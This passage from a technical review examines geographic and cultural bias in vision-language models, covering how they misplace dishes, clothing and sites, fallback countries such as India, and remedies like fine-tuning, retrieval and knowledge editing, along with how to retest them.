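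GeoBiaset's best feature is its check on the editing. The researchers blacked out the added person, then blacked out exactly the same area of the original. GeoCLIP scored 72.7% on the edited pictures and 73.4% on the originals, so changes elsewhere in the picture cost it less than a point. The check also lets them divide up GeoCLIP's total loss of 26.6 points:

- 8.5 points because the person hides part of the scene
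- 0.7 points because the generator altered the background
- 8.4 points because of the face, which the researchers measured by blurring it
- 9.0 points because of the rest of the person, including clothes and skin.

Niccoli and colleagues attribute the last two amounts to the person's demographic features. That claim is slightly too strong, because any large figure in the foreground might distract a model, whatever the person looks like. They also made this division for only one specialised system. Still, the same masking would work for MixCuBe and for generated backgrounds, and would resolve many of the doubts about them.

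Typical clothing lowered GeoCLIP's accuracy by another 15.5 points for Black people, 10.6 for East Asians and 9.0 for Southeast Asians, but by only 1.6 for white people. Some of this difference comes from the clothing lists. They include kente cloth for Black people and kimonos for East Asians, while white people wear suits, jeans and trench coats, which are weak clues to location.

The clothing result shows that the models connect garments with parts of the world. A tester would hope to find this in a test of clothing recognition, and it is an error in GeoBiaset only because the question is about the street.

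### When context is a fair clue

A person who can't tell Azerbaijani plov from Uzbek plov would be sensible to look at the street sign behind it. To decide whether a model should do the same, it helps to treat the item and the setting as two pieces of evidence. If they are roughly independent, the odds of country A against country B are

prior odds × strength of the item × strength of the setting,

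where the strength of each is how many times likelier it is in a picture of A's food than in a picture of B's.

Suppose the plov looks the same in both countries, so its strength is 1, and a sign in Azerbaijani is 20 times likelier beside Azerbaijani plov. With even prior odds, the model should favour Azerbaijan by 20 to 1. Now suppose a plate of kimchi favours South Korea over Azerbaijan by 1,000 to 1 and stands beneath the same sign. The odds are still 50 to 1 for South Korea, and a model that answers "Azerbaijan" has given the sign far too much weight. (All these numbers are invented.)

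An answer that follows a cue is a clear error only if the item alone identifies the country. This matters most for the flags of nearby countries that Irawan and colleagues used. A person who sees Indonesian batik under a Malaysian flag might reasonably say "Malaysia". Testing people on the edited pictures would show how many of the models' errors are of this kind. If people from the region follow the flag 30% of the time and the model does so 54% of the time, the model's excess is 24 percentage points.

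The right answer also depends on how the question is worded. Given a photo of ramen near the Eiffel Tower, a good model should use the landmark to answer "France" when asked "Where am I?", but should answer "Japan" when asked "What country is this dish from?" A tester can ask both questions about the same edited pictures. A model that names the same country both times is probably not distinguishing the dish from the place.

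A person's apparent ethnicity is harder to defend as a clue, even though it carries some information. Most people who eat kimchi in photographs probably look Korean, so a model that relies on faces may score well on an ordinary test. Its errors will fall on migrants, mixed families and anyone else whose appearance is not typical of the country, such as a Black woman in Seoul photographed with her dinner. If such pictures are rare in the test, these errors will barely change the average accuracy, so testers should report separate scores in each country for people who look typical of it and people who don't.

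## Which countries models fall back on, and why

When a model doesn't recognise a Nepalese dish, it usually still names a country, and it names some countries far more often than others. A fallback country is one that a model names too often when it is wrong. Per-country accuracy can't show which countries these are, because it counts every wrong answer the same way.

### Reading the wrong answers

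A confusion matrix is a table of true against predicted countries, which shows which countries a model predicts when it is wrong. In this invented example, a model was tested on 100 dishes from each of four countries. Each row shows its predictions for one country's dishes.

| True country | "India" | "Nepal" | "Sri Lanka" | "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 90 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Nepal | 45 | 50 | 4 | 1 |
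| Sri Lanka | 38 | 3 | 57 | 2 |
| Italy | 2 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Times named | 175 | 57 | 66 | 102 |

Over-prediction is the number of times the model names a country divided by the number of times that country is the right answer. It is 175/100 = 1.75 for India, 0.57 for Nepal, 0.66 for Sri Lanka and 1.02 for Italy. India is the fallback country, since the model answered "India" in 85 of its 105 errors.

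India also has a high accuracy, 90%, partly because the model answers "India" so often. Only 90 of its 175 "India" answers are right (51%), compared with 50 of its 57 "Nepal" answers (88%), so its "Nepal" answers are more reliable. A country's over-prediction ratio equals its accuracy divided by the share of answers naming it that are right, which for India is 0.90/0.51 = 1.75.

The ratio depends on which countries are in the test. Without the Nepalese and Sri Lankan dishes, India's ratio would be 0.92, and the test wouldn't show that the model falls back on India. A ratio of 1 also doesn't prove that a model is accurate. If it labelled half the Nepalese dishes Sri Lankan and half the Sri Lankan dishes Nepalese, both countries would score 1. Testers should publish the whole table, or at least the most common wrong answers for each country.

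### Where the wrong answers go

Kadiyala and colleagues found that all six models over-predicted the United States, India and Brazil on Country211, the collection of geotagged photographs. The models' open-ended accuracy was 67.2% for the United States, 78.3% for India and 47.7% for Brazil. Accuracy was highest for Japan, at 81.2%, and Japan is not one of the three, so good recognition doesn't have to come with over-prediction.

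The researchers also write that, aside from neighbouring and similar countries, the models assigned most pictures from Africa and rural South America to India. This can't be literally true, because the models correctly placed 67.8% of the Moroccan pictures, 60.5% of the Egyptian ones and 56.0% of the Kenyan ones. For most North African countries, they report roughly 80 to 120 out of 600 answers, apparently meaning answers of "India". That would be 13% to 20%, which is still a lot for a country on another continent.

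Dishes show a similar pattern. When the ten models in *World in a Frame* named the wrong country for a dish pictured on a plain white background, they often chose another country on the same continent. They also frequently assigned African and Asian dishes to India or China, and European and North American ones to the United States. When the pictures showed streets or landmarks behind the food, the wrong answers clustered on Mexico and Japan. A model's fallback countries can therefore change with the kind of picture, so a tester can't assume that a list from one test will hold in another.

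Irawan and colleagues added flags and landmarks to pictures, then looked separately at the wrong answers that did not match the country of the added flag or landmark. India made up 9.1% of these answers for GPT-5, China 6.7% and Japan 3.0%. India and China were also among the three most common wrong answers for every other model.

If the errors had been spread evenly over the test's 57 countries, each would have received about 1.8%. India received five times that share, but Japan received less than twice. The three countries together account for only 19% of these errors, so removing GPT-5's bias toward them would leave most of its mistakes.

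Models given no picture also favour certain countries. Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026), in *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, had eight models write recipes for 500 dishes, including versions adapted to other countries, such as a Jamaican couscous. The models named the wrong country in the recipe's title in 25% to 50% of cases when the prompt did not mention a country, and in 15% to 40% when it did.

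Most of these errors stayed within a region. The models mistook Taiwan and Japan for China, Tunisia for Morocco, and Spain for Italy or Mexico. The countries they wrongly named most often were South Korea, Morocco, Greece, Thailand, Italy, France, China and the United States.

These eight countries also have the most recipes in the collection that Carichon and colleagues used, which weakens the finding. If a model asked for a Jamaican version of Moroccan couscous keeps "Moroccan" in the title, that may count as an error towards Morocco, and a collection with many Moroccan dishes gives the model many chances to make it. Dividing each country's error count by its share of the dishes would show how much of the pattern remains. Writing a recipe title is also a more open-ended task than answering "Which country is this dish from?" Still, failures of image recognition can't explain any of these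 errors, so at least some confusion between countries must come from the language model.

### Is it a Western bias?

Many researchers describe errors like these as a Western bias, and some evidence supports this. The United States is a fallback country on Country211 and for European dishes. Niccoli and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' answers for African photographs shifted towards richer countries and the Global North. They also cite a study in which models favoured economically developed and densely populated regions, although some densely populated countries, such as India, are not Western.

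In one of the clearest examples, an image encoder that Pouget and colleagues trained only on English captions mistook São Paulo's cathedral for the Notre-Dame Basilica in Montreal.

India, China and Brazil repeatedly appear as fallback countries, which is evidence against calling the bias Western. Kadiyala and colleagues say their results contradict the usual assumption of Western bias. *World in a Frame* describes the pattern it finds as a bias towards "high-resource (WEIRD)" countries, where WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. India and China fit the description "high-resource" reasonably well but are not WEIRD.

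The models also scored poorly on some Western countries. In the open-ended Country211 test, they averaged 18.8% on Austria and 21.0% on Belgium, but 64.2% on Thailand, 62.8% on Cambodia and 61.5% on Myanmar.

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "Western bias" to mean both lower accuracy on non-Western pictures and a tendency to mistake them for Western ones. A model can be less accurate on African pictures than on American ones and still mislabel the African ones as Indian. In that case, the phrase may fit the accuracy gap, but it doesn't fit the errors. For the tests described here, "a bias towards a few large, well-known countries" is closer to the results, and a list of the countries with their over-prediction ratios is better still.

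### How much the training data explains

The usual explanation is that models have seen more pictures from the fallback countries. Kadiyala and colleagues suggest this, but also that these countries may have more distinctive features. Irawan and colleagues suggest that India and China are common in training data, perhaps because tourists photograph them so much. But neither group measured the training data of the models it tested, and outsiders can't do so for most commercial models. Both groups inferred the countries' share of the data from the models' errors, so those errors can't also be evidence that the share caused them.

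Public collections allow a rough check. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) counts the captions that contain a country's name or adjective in a collection of 400 million pictures. China has the most (1.78 million), followed by France (1.71 million), the United States (1.67 million), India (1.59 million) and Japan (1.04 million). Models fall back on four of these five countries in at least one of the picture tests.

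France is the exception, because it has more captions than India, yet none of the three picture studies reports it as a main fallback country. The count may overstate France's share, since a caption that mentions French doors or a French bulldog need not belong to a picture of France. It may also understate the American share, because people tend to write "Texas" without naming the country. Basu and colleagues matched cities and regions to their countries as well, and found that the United States and the United Kingdom ranked highest in all three English collections they examined.

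Models don't always do badly on countries that are underrepresented in captions. Basu and colleagues name Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti as countries that appear in captions less often than their real share of houses, roads and similar things would suggest. On Country211, the models scored 11.7% on Zimbabwe and 27.8% on Haiti, as the data explanation predicts, but 62.8% on Cambodia. Perhaps Cambodia's temples make it easier to recognise despite the shortage of captions.

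The variety of a country's pictures may matter as well as their number. Basu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.54) between the number of pictures of a country and how much they differ from one another. In the collection they examined, Norway has more pictures than Mexico, but they are less varied, and many show mountains and bridges. Varied pictures of a country will resemble more of the photographs that a model can't place, which might make the model more likely to fall back on that country, though none of these studies tested this.

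The strongest evidence that training data affects recognition comes from an experiment by Pouget and colleagues, who controlled the training data. They trained the same kind of image encoder on three versions of a web collection: only the pictures with English captions, the pictures with captions in any language, and those same pictures with every caption machine-translated into English. Each encoder processed 10 billion picture-caption pairs, and they trained three encoders on each version to check that the differences weren't due to chance. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

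| Test | English captions only | All languages | All, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Country of an everyday object (GeoDE) | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| ImageNet, mostly Western pictures | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

The first and last columns are the fairest comparison because both encoders took only English text. The encoder in the last column did better on landmarks and countries because it was trained on a wider range of pictures. It did slightly worse on ImageNet, so a developer who relied on that standard test would have kept the English filter without noticing that it lowered the landmark and country scores.

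The 13-point gain on GeoDE came from a test in which the researchers froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on its image features, using at most 25 pictures from each country. Because the numbers were small and similar across countries, the classifier was unlikely to favour India or the United States. The English-only encoder's features must therefore have contained less information about where a picture came from. This means a lack of varied data can prevent a model from detecting differences between countries, as well as making it more likely to guess a common country.

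This experiment is limited evidence for why models fall back on particular countries. The encoders date from 2024 and can't answer questions in words, and none of the tests in the table is about food or festivals. Pouget and colleagues also give only examples of which wrong answers the encoders chose. A developer could settle the matter by training one model twice, changing only the share of Indian pictures, and counting how often each version wrongly answers "India".

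### When the best guess is wrong

Unequal data can produce a fallback country even if the model has learned every country's food correctly. Suppose a photograph shows lentils, rice and a vegetable curry on a steel plate. Half of all Nepalese food pictures look like this, but only 30% of Indian ones do, so the photograph itself favours Nepal. Now suppose that the training data has 20 Indian pictures for every Nepalese one. Then the probability that the picture is Nepalese is

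(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 20) = 0.5/6.5 ≈ 8%.

Counting pictures gives the same answer. Of 100 Nepalese pictures, 50 look like this, and of 2,000 Indian pictures, 600 do. Only 50 of those 650 pictures are Nepalese, so "India" is right 92% of the time. If both countries had equally many pictures, the probability of Nepal would be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5%, and "Nepal" would be the better answer. (All the numbers are invented.)

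A model that always gives the most probable answer says "India" for all 650 and gets every one of the 50 Nepalese pictures wrong.

A model that labels Nepalese food as Indian may still know something about Nepalese food, even if it seems to fail badly on a test with equal numbers of pictures from each country. Falling back on India is reasonable if the pictures people send come in the same proportions as the training data. Balancing the training data by population wouldn't help much, because India has nearly 50 times as many people as Nepal.

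The best guess depends on where the user lives. If nine out of ten food pictures from a user in Kathmandu show Nepalese food, the probability that the same plate is Nepalese is (0.9 × 0.5)/(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 94%. A model that answers "India" regardless of the user's location would therefore guess poorly here.

This error can reasonably be called a bias in the statistical sense, since it always goes in the same direction. Calling it unfair requires a further reason, and the example provides one, because guessing India gets the most answers right overall but puts all the mistakes on pictures from Nepal. A developer who wants the model to work equally well for both countries has to accept more mistakes on Indian pictures.

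The guessing argument also helps explain the puzzle of France. A good guess depends on both how common a country is and how well the picture fits it. A photograph of a village with an unpaved road resembles many pictures of India and few of France, so a model that can't place an African village may well choose India, however many French pictures it has seen. Brazil, with its rainforest, beaches, huge cities and varied population, might also fit many unfamiliar scenes. This is a conjecture, but it accounts for the three fallback countries on Country211 better than the number of captions alone.

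A distinctive picture can outweigh a country's rarity. In the example, the photograph would have to fit Nepal more than 20 times as well as India for "Nepal" to be the better answer. Many real pictures probably are that distinctive, since the models tested on Country211 correctly identified 65.0% of the Nepalese photographs even though they over-predicted India.

A tester can check whether a model is guessing by asking it for the three most likely countries instead of one. If Nepal usually comes second to India for pictures from Nepal, the model has recognised something and is choosing the more common country. If Nepal isn't on the list, the problem is more likely a lack of knowledge. The tester can also tell the model that every country has the same number of pictures in the test, then see whether it answers "India" less often.

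### Not knowing and not seeing

A model may link a dish's name to the right country but still fail to recognise the dish in a photograph. *Tanawpamana* (De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti, 2026) tests these two abilities separately, using 499 heritage sites in the Philippines, including churches, bridges and forts. Seven models placed each site in Metro Manila, Luzon, the Visayas or Mindanao, once from its name and once from a photograph.

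All seven models did worse with the photograph. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost the least, 7.6 points (from 91.2% to 83.6%), and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 7.8. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each lost 24.0 points. A model that always answered "Luzon" would score 34.7%.

The models evidently had information about where many of the sites were but couldn't use it when given only a picture. De Leon and colleagues read a sample of Gemini's explanations and found that in most of its errors on photographs, it mistook the building for another one and gave that building's location.

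The drop probably overstates the problem, because some names reveal the location. A model can place Manila Cathedral in Metro Manila without knowing anything about architecture. The task is also limited to areas within one country, and the researchers didn't test people, so they can't say how many of the photographs a Filipino could place. But the method is easy to apply to food and clothing, and Lavrouk et al. and Zeng et al. found similar gains when they gave models the names of dishes.

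When a model assigns a photograph of a dish to the wrong country, a tester can ask it two more questions. The first is what the dish is called. The second, asked in a new conversation without the picture, is which country the dish comes from. The second question should use the dish's correct name, even if the model gave a different one.

| Names the dish from the picture | Gives the country from the name | Likely problem |
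|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | It doesn't recognise the dish |
| Yes | No | It doesn't know where the dish comes from |
| No | No | Both |
| Yes | Yes | Something else in the picture misled it, or it didn't connect the two facts |

In the test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o could name most Azerbaijani dishes but usually got their country wrong, so many of its errors must belong in the second or fourth row. Nobody gave it only a dish's name and asked for the country, which would have shown which row they belong in.

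### Look-alikes and doubtful labels

Pictures from some countries are hard to tell apart however much data a model has. The Philippine test measured this by asking models to match sites with their names. When the wrong options were different kinds of structure, such as a bridge and a fort for a photograph of a church, the models scored between 90.0% and 99.2%. When all the options were the same kind of structure, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell by 6.3 points and the other six models' scores fell by between 25.6 and 31.5.

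A model trained specifically to tell similar countries apart can still confuse them. *GeoSEAN* (2026) describes a classifier trained to identify Southeast Asian countries from street scenes. Its remaining errors were mostly between countries that look alike, such as Cambodia and Thailand or Indonesia and Thailand, which share roadside plants, markets, motorcycles and low buildings.

The confusion table helps to distinguish resemblance from a fallback habit. If a model confuses two countries only because they look alike, it should usually do so in both directions. In the invented example, it called 45 Nepalese dishes Indian but only four Indian dishes Nepalese, which suggests that resemblance isn't the whole cause. The test can mislead, though, because a large country may cook everything its small neighbour does and many other dishes too. Most of the small country's dishes would then look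 like the large one's, but not the other way round.

Some fallback answers may be right. Chapatis and samosas are everyday food in Kenya, but they have Indian roots. If a test labels a plate of them "Kenya" and asks where the dish originally comes from, "India" is a better answer than the label. Before calculating over-prediction, a tester should ask people from both countries to review a sample of the answers that named the fallback country, then remove the pictures for which that answer is defensible.

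## Reducing the gap and checking that it has shrunk

The right remedy depends on why a model fails. A model whose training data had no pictures of mohinga needs some, while one that can recognise the soup but answers "Mexico" because of the street behind the bowl needs training to ignore the background. Developers can train a model further, give it information along with the question, edit individual facts stored in it or replace it with a newer model. Researchers have tested all of these methods but have seldom checked whether they narrowed the gap between countries.

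### More pictures from the missing countries

The most direct remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *CultureVLM* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 19,682 items from 188 countries, including dishes, festivals, traditional clothing and landmarks. GPT-4o picked the items from Wikipedia articles. For each one, the researchers took five pictures from Google Images and used four for training and one for testing. All the questions about the pictures are multiple choice.

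Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, from 51.2% to 88.0% on questions about what a picture shows. Across all three kinds of question in the test, the gap between the best and worst continents fell from 9.5 points to 1.3. But the training covered every item in the test, and only the pictures were new, so the result shows that a model can learn a long list of items, not that it would recognise a dish missing from the list.

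The researchers came closer to answering that in a second experiment. They fine-tuned the same model five times, each time on items from a single continent, and tested each version on items from all five continents. The table shows the percentage of recognition questions each version answered correctly.

| Trained on | Africa | Asia | Europe | Americas | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 85.79 | 72.69 | 70.54 | 71.37 | 69.74 |
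| Asia | 75.78 | 88.62 | 75.04 | 75.84 | 75.26 |
| Europe | 77.61 | 75.64 | 86.89 | 75.62 | 76.05 |
| Americas | 75.35 | 73.24 | 72.52 | 86.00 | 76.05 |
| Oceania | 64.05 | 63.14 | 63.60 | 65.28 | 83.95 |

The version trained only on European items still answered 77.61% of the African questions correctly. If the original model's African score was near its overall score of 51.2%, most of the improvement on African questions did not require African pictures.

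The improvement that carried over may have little to do with culture. LLaVA may simply have got better at this type of multiple-choice question, or learned patterns in the answer options, which GPT-4o wrote for both training and testing. Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell only slightly when they used just 5% of the training examples, or about 10,000. Those could cover at most half of the items, so the model can't have gained mainly by learning items one by one.

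Recognition of particular items carried over much less. On every continent, the version trained on local items beat the best of the others by 8 to 13 points. A developer who wants a model to recognise African food and clothing therefore needs pictures of them, but adding only those can create a new gap. The version trained on African items scored 15 points higher on Africa than on Europe.

The researchers suggest that the Oceania version did badly on other regions because Oceania's data is distinct. A simpler explanation is that there was less of that data. The published scores are consistent with a test in which about 380 of roughly 11,000 recognition questions were on Oceania.

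Training a model on one kind of item doesn't fully prepare it for another. Liu and colleagues found that a version trained on food, plants, animals, scenery and markets scored 74.9% on a group that includes clothing and festivals, while a version trained on that group scored 88.6%. They don't separate food, clothing and festivals any further.

After the full training, LLaVA's accuracy rose by 7% on average on CVQA, a test with questions written by people who knew each country. This is the best sign that the training taught the model something useful, though CVQA is also multiple choice.

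### Training a model to ignore the background

More pictures of a dish may not help if the model relies on the background. In *World in a Frame*, adding a background roughly halved accuracy. The paper tested three remedies on two open models: telling the model to concentrate on the dish, asking it to reason step by step, and fine-tuning it on about 5,000 pictures, starting with single dishes and then adding second dishes and backgrounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

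| Model and remedy | Dish alone | Second dish | Background | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-9B, no remedy | 13.89 | 10.74 | 5.65 | 6.14 |
| Told to concentrate | 16.67 | 14.07 | 6.00 | 6.07 |
| Step by step | 15.28 | 14.81 | 6.62 | 6.73 |
| Fine-tuned | 15.28 | 11.85 | 8.59 | 8.95 |
| InternVL3-8B, no remedy | 11.11 | 5.19 | 2.14 | 3.33 |
| Told to concentrate | 9.72 | 8.52 | 2.62 | 3.47 |
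| Step by step | 9.72 | 7.78 | 2.65 | 2.74 |
| Fine-tuned | 9.72 | 8.15 | 4.16 | 5.14 |

The paper doesn't specify whether these figures count correct dish names, correct countries or answers that got both right. They probably count names. On the full test, Ovis named 15.2% of the dishes shown alone and 7.7% of those with a background, while its country scores were 28.5% and 13.3%. If they do count names, the table shows little about whether the models got better at identifying countries.

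Fine-tuning helped most on pictures with a background. Ovis improved from 5.65% to 8.59% on these, but only from 13.89% to 15.28% on dishes alone, which is probably a change from 10 to 11 correct answers out of 72. InternVL got one fewer right. The training seems to have reduced distraction without teaching the models much about unfamiliar food, as expected, since the test dishes were not in the training set.

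Most of the distraction also remained after fine-tuning. A background lowered Ovis's score by 8.2 points before fine-tuning and by 6.7 points afterwards. Even that improvement may not hold for other scenes. The researchers split the pictures into training and test sets by dish, but every dish appears in front of the same 50 backgrounds, so the models could have learned to ignore those particular streets and landmarks. Testing them on new backgrounds would show whether the improvement carries over.

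Prompting the models to concentrate requires no training, and it raised both models' scores by about 3 points when the image included a second dish. Scores barely changed in the background tests. Only fine-tuning produced statistically significant gains.

Step-by-step reasoning was less dependable. It raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others, and it made both models' answers about the same dish less consistent across different backgrounds. The researchers read the new errors and found that the reasoning often gave the background more weight. If a model begins by describing the Eiffel Tower behind a bowl of ramen, France is already part of its reasoning when it considers the dish.

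Liu and colleagues found a similar problem without any conflicting cue. When they asked models to describe the picture in detail and then compare the options, recognition got worse in most cases, often because the description included things that weren't in the picture. These findings come mainly from small or older models that were instructed to reason. They may not apply to models trained to reason, since pasted flags misled GPT-5 less on its high reasoning setting than on its minimal one.

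### Supplying the knowledge with the question

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put the missing information in the prompt. *CROPE* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can use that information. Its 1,060 yes-or-no questions ask whether a picture shows a particular item, such as a thavil, a South Indian drum. When the right answer is no, the picture usually shows something similar. The items come from speakers of Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin.

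The models received the question alone or with the item's Wikipedia summary, a captioned example picture, or both. The extra material seldom helped, and at most three of the seven open models that accept several pictures at once did better with it. The Wikipedia summary made all the models answer "yes" more often, so they accepted more look-alikes. One model improved steadily with a second and third example picture, but the third lowered the scores of the other models tested.

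The descriptions were good enough to be useful. Given the same material, people who mostly didn't know the items scored 73.1 with the text, 74.5 with the picture and 80.9 with both. These are F1 scores, which balance missed items against false alarms and have a maximum of 100. Most of the models could also use the text when the choice was easy, for example between a drink and an animal. They failed when they had to match a description to fine details, as they must to tell one country's version of a dish from another's.

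The open models in that test had at most 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and date from 2024 or earlier. More recent models can make much better use of a prompt, but their answers to unrelated questions can get worse. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called IKE, which retrieves 32 worked examples and places them in the prompt with the corrected answer. Three models then named the item in 96% to 100% of new pictures. But on unrelated questions about other pictures, they preserved only 27% to 32% of their earlier performance, apparently because the added material distracted them.

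The high scores probably show mainly that the models could copy a name from the prompt. A system in everyday use has to find the right name first. If it searches by appearance, and its encoder can't distinguish Azerbaijani plov from Uzbek plov, it may retrieve the Uzbek entry, making the model more likely to repeat its mistake.

Retrieval can even widen the gap between countries if the source covers some better than others. Nikandrou and colleagues found when collecting their items that Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata cover African regions thinly. They cite several systems that retrieve cultural information, such as M4-RAG (2026), and regard them as a complement to changing the model. Anyone testing such a system should report, for each country, how often it finds the right entry and how often the model answers correctly once it has that entry.

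### Correcting what a model has stored

Knowledge editing corrects a single answer by changing a small part of a trained model or adding a small part to it. The 2026 study tested this with CulturalBind, a set of 3,216 pictures of 1,090 items from 14 regions. About 40% of the items are food and drink. The researchers took items that a model had failed to recognise, edited the model using one picture and the name of each item, and tested it again.

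An edit is useful only if it carries over to new pictures. For example, a model that has learned to name a nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, in one photograph should also recognise a different nadaswaram in another room. The table shows results, in per cent, for Qwen3-VL 4B after single edits to 871 failures.

| What the method does | Same picture | New picture of the item | Unrelated picture questions preserved | Facts about the pictured item |
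|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains the link between encoder and language model | 98.5 | 25.1 | 77.7 | 16.0 |
| Retrains part of the last language layer | 100.0 | 63.4 | 84.2 | 14.1 |
| MEND: a second network works out the change | 92.3 | 85.9 | 82.3 | 12.5 |
| GRACE: stores a correction for near-identical inputs | 99.5 | 4.6 | 97.4 | 15.0 |
| WISE-T: sends some questions to an edited copy of one layer | 100.0 | 98.1 | 38.4 | 8.0 |
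| WISE-V: the same, but chooses by the picture | 83.8 | 79.6 | 72.9 | 10.5 |

Every method corrected the model's answers for most of the original pictures, but success on new pictures ranged from 4.6% to 98.1%. GRACE applies its correction only when the input almost matches the stored one, so a new photograph rarely triggers it. WISE-T recognises new pictures well but also changes answers to unrelated questions. Of the methods tested, MEND best balances recognising new pictures with leaving unrelated answers unchanged.

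After an edit teaches a model the word "plov", the model might call every rice dish plov. This kind of mistake matters most for neighbouring cuisines, but none of these measures covers it, including the unrelated questions, which come from a general picture test. A tester should therefore add pictures of the closest look-alikes and count how often the model gives them the new name.

The last column shows that correcting the name a model gives an item does little to change its other answers about that item. For example, a model edited to label a dish plov may still give the wrong country for it. The researchers asked factual questions about the pictured item, such as where people play this wind instrument at weddings. Across all methods and models, including IKE, accuracy on these questions and on text-only questions about an item's appearance stayed between 7% and 28%. Most answers were the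 same as before the edit.

Editing also becomes unreliable as corrections accumulate, with performance dropping sharply by the 50th edit. After the researchers retrained part of the last language layer for each new item in turn, Qwen3-VL 4B recognised the original picture for 54.4% of the most recent quarter of items but only 19.2% of the earliest quarter. Fifty dishes are too few to cover one country's food, let alone that of every country models recognise poorly, so for now editing suits a few important corrections better than a general repair.

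### Newer and larger models

Waiting for a larger model may not reduce the gap much, because larger models can usually describe more items from their names but don't necessarily recognise many more of them. In CulturalBind, the share of items that Qwen3-VL could describe rose from 56.2% to 77.4% between the 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, while its recognition score rose only from 34.6% to 36.3%. GPT-5.2 described 90.5% of the items and scored 44.6% on recognising them. Food and drink had the lowest recognition scores of the six kinds of item, averaging 24.6% across models.

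A new generation of models can bring larger gains than an increase in size alone. *PUMA* (Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents a Polish test that includes 300 tasks about pictures, 100 in each of three subjects. Answers are marked by fixed rules, and a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every requirement. The table gives the percentage of tasks that some of the models completed.

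| Model | History and culture | Contemporary life | Geography and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 | 39 | 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74 | 73 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 40 | 53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82 | 79 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 72 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 83 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 76 | 62 | 85 |

GPT-5.5 scored about 30 points higher than GPT-4o in every subject, and Gemini 3.5 Flash improved even more on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These differences are too large to be due to chance. The table has only one Claude model, so it doesn't show how Claude has changed.

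Claude Fable 5 did worst on contemporary life, which covers film, television, the internet, sport and current politics. It scored 14 points lower there than on history and culture, although with 100 tasks in each the margin of error is about 13 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also weaker on contemporary life, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was not. A plausible reason for the weakness is that less text and fewer pictures exist about a recent television programme than about a famous painting, but the test doesn't establish the cause.

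The GPT models lost some points because they refused to identify people or works of art, even historical ones, more often than other models did. A new version that refuses less often will score higher even if it knows no more about Poland, so testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

### Why a rising score can hide a growing gap

Dadas and colleagues tested only Polish material, so their results can't show whether Poland is catching up with any other country. Suppose a model's score rises from 43% to 75% on Polish pictures and from 55% to 92% on equally difficult British ones. Polish users get much better answers, but the gap has grown from 12 points to 17. (The British figures are invented.)

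On the CultureVLM test, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter version for Asia (73.9% against 72.7%), Africa (76.6% against 73.6%) and the Americas (80.7% against 78.9%). The gap between Africa and the Americas was smaller in the larger model, but the gap between Asia and the Americas was slightly wider. These changes are small, and some may be due to chance, but they show why a developer has to name the countries or regions before claiming that the gap has shrunk.

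A gap can also shrink because the test is too easy. GPT-4o scored around 90% on every continent in the CultureVLM test, with 2.2 points between the best and the worst. On CulturalVQA's open-ended questions, the same model scored 16 points higher on Canada than on Ethiopia. When a model's score on its best country is close to 100%, that score can barely rise, so any progress on other countries narrows the gap, though harder questions may widen it again.

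Finally, the gap may have shrunk because the model got worse on images from the better-served country. If accuracy on British images falls from 90% to 80% and accuracy on Azerbaijani images stays at 40%, the gap narrows by 10 points even though the model has improved for neither country.

### How to retest after a change

A convincing retest compares the old and new versions on the same fresh pictures. The procedure below works whether the change was fine-tuning, retrieval, editing or a new model.

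1. **Name the comparison in advance.** Before seeing any results, write down which countries should improve, which gap should shrink and how large a loss elsewhere would be unacceptable.
2. **Collect new pictures of two sorts.** Some should show items that were in the training set, and others should show items that were not. Report them separately. For CulturalBind, the researchers kept all pictures of an item in either the training or the test part, which prevents a model from practising on an item that it will meet in the test.
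3. **Leave the scoring alone.** Use the same question, answer options, accepted names and marking program for both versions. Run the old version again on the new pictures instead of reusing its published score, because the new pictures may be easier or harder.
4. **Publish each country's result before and after.** Give the number of pictures and the margin of error for the change as well as for the gap.
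5. **Look for losses.** Check the countries that nobody tried to improve, starting with neighbours, and include a general test of the model's other abilities.
6. **Check for tuning to the test.** Compare the improvement on the old test with the improvement on the new pictures.

A hypothetical example shows why neighbouring countries matter. A developer adds thousands of Azerbaijani pictures to a model's training data, then tests the old and new versions on 100 new pictures per country.

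| Country | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 90% | 91% | +1 |
| Georgia | 55% | 41% | −14 |
| Myanmar | 45% | 47% | +2 |
| Azerbaijan | 40% | 62% | +22 |

The gap between the UK and Azerbaijan has fallen from 50 points to 29, but the gap between the UK and Georgia has grown from 35 to 50, so the largest gap in the table is still 50 points. Someone who looked only at the average over the four countries, which has risen by almost 3 points, would miss this.

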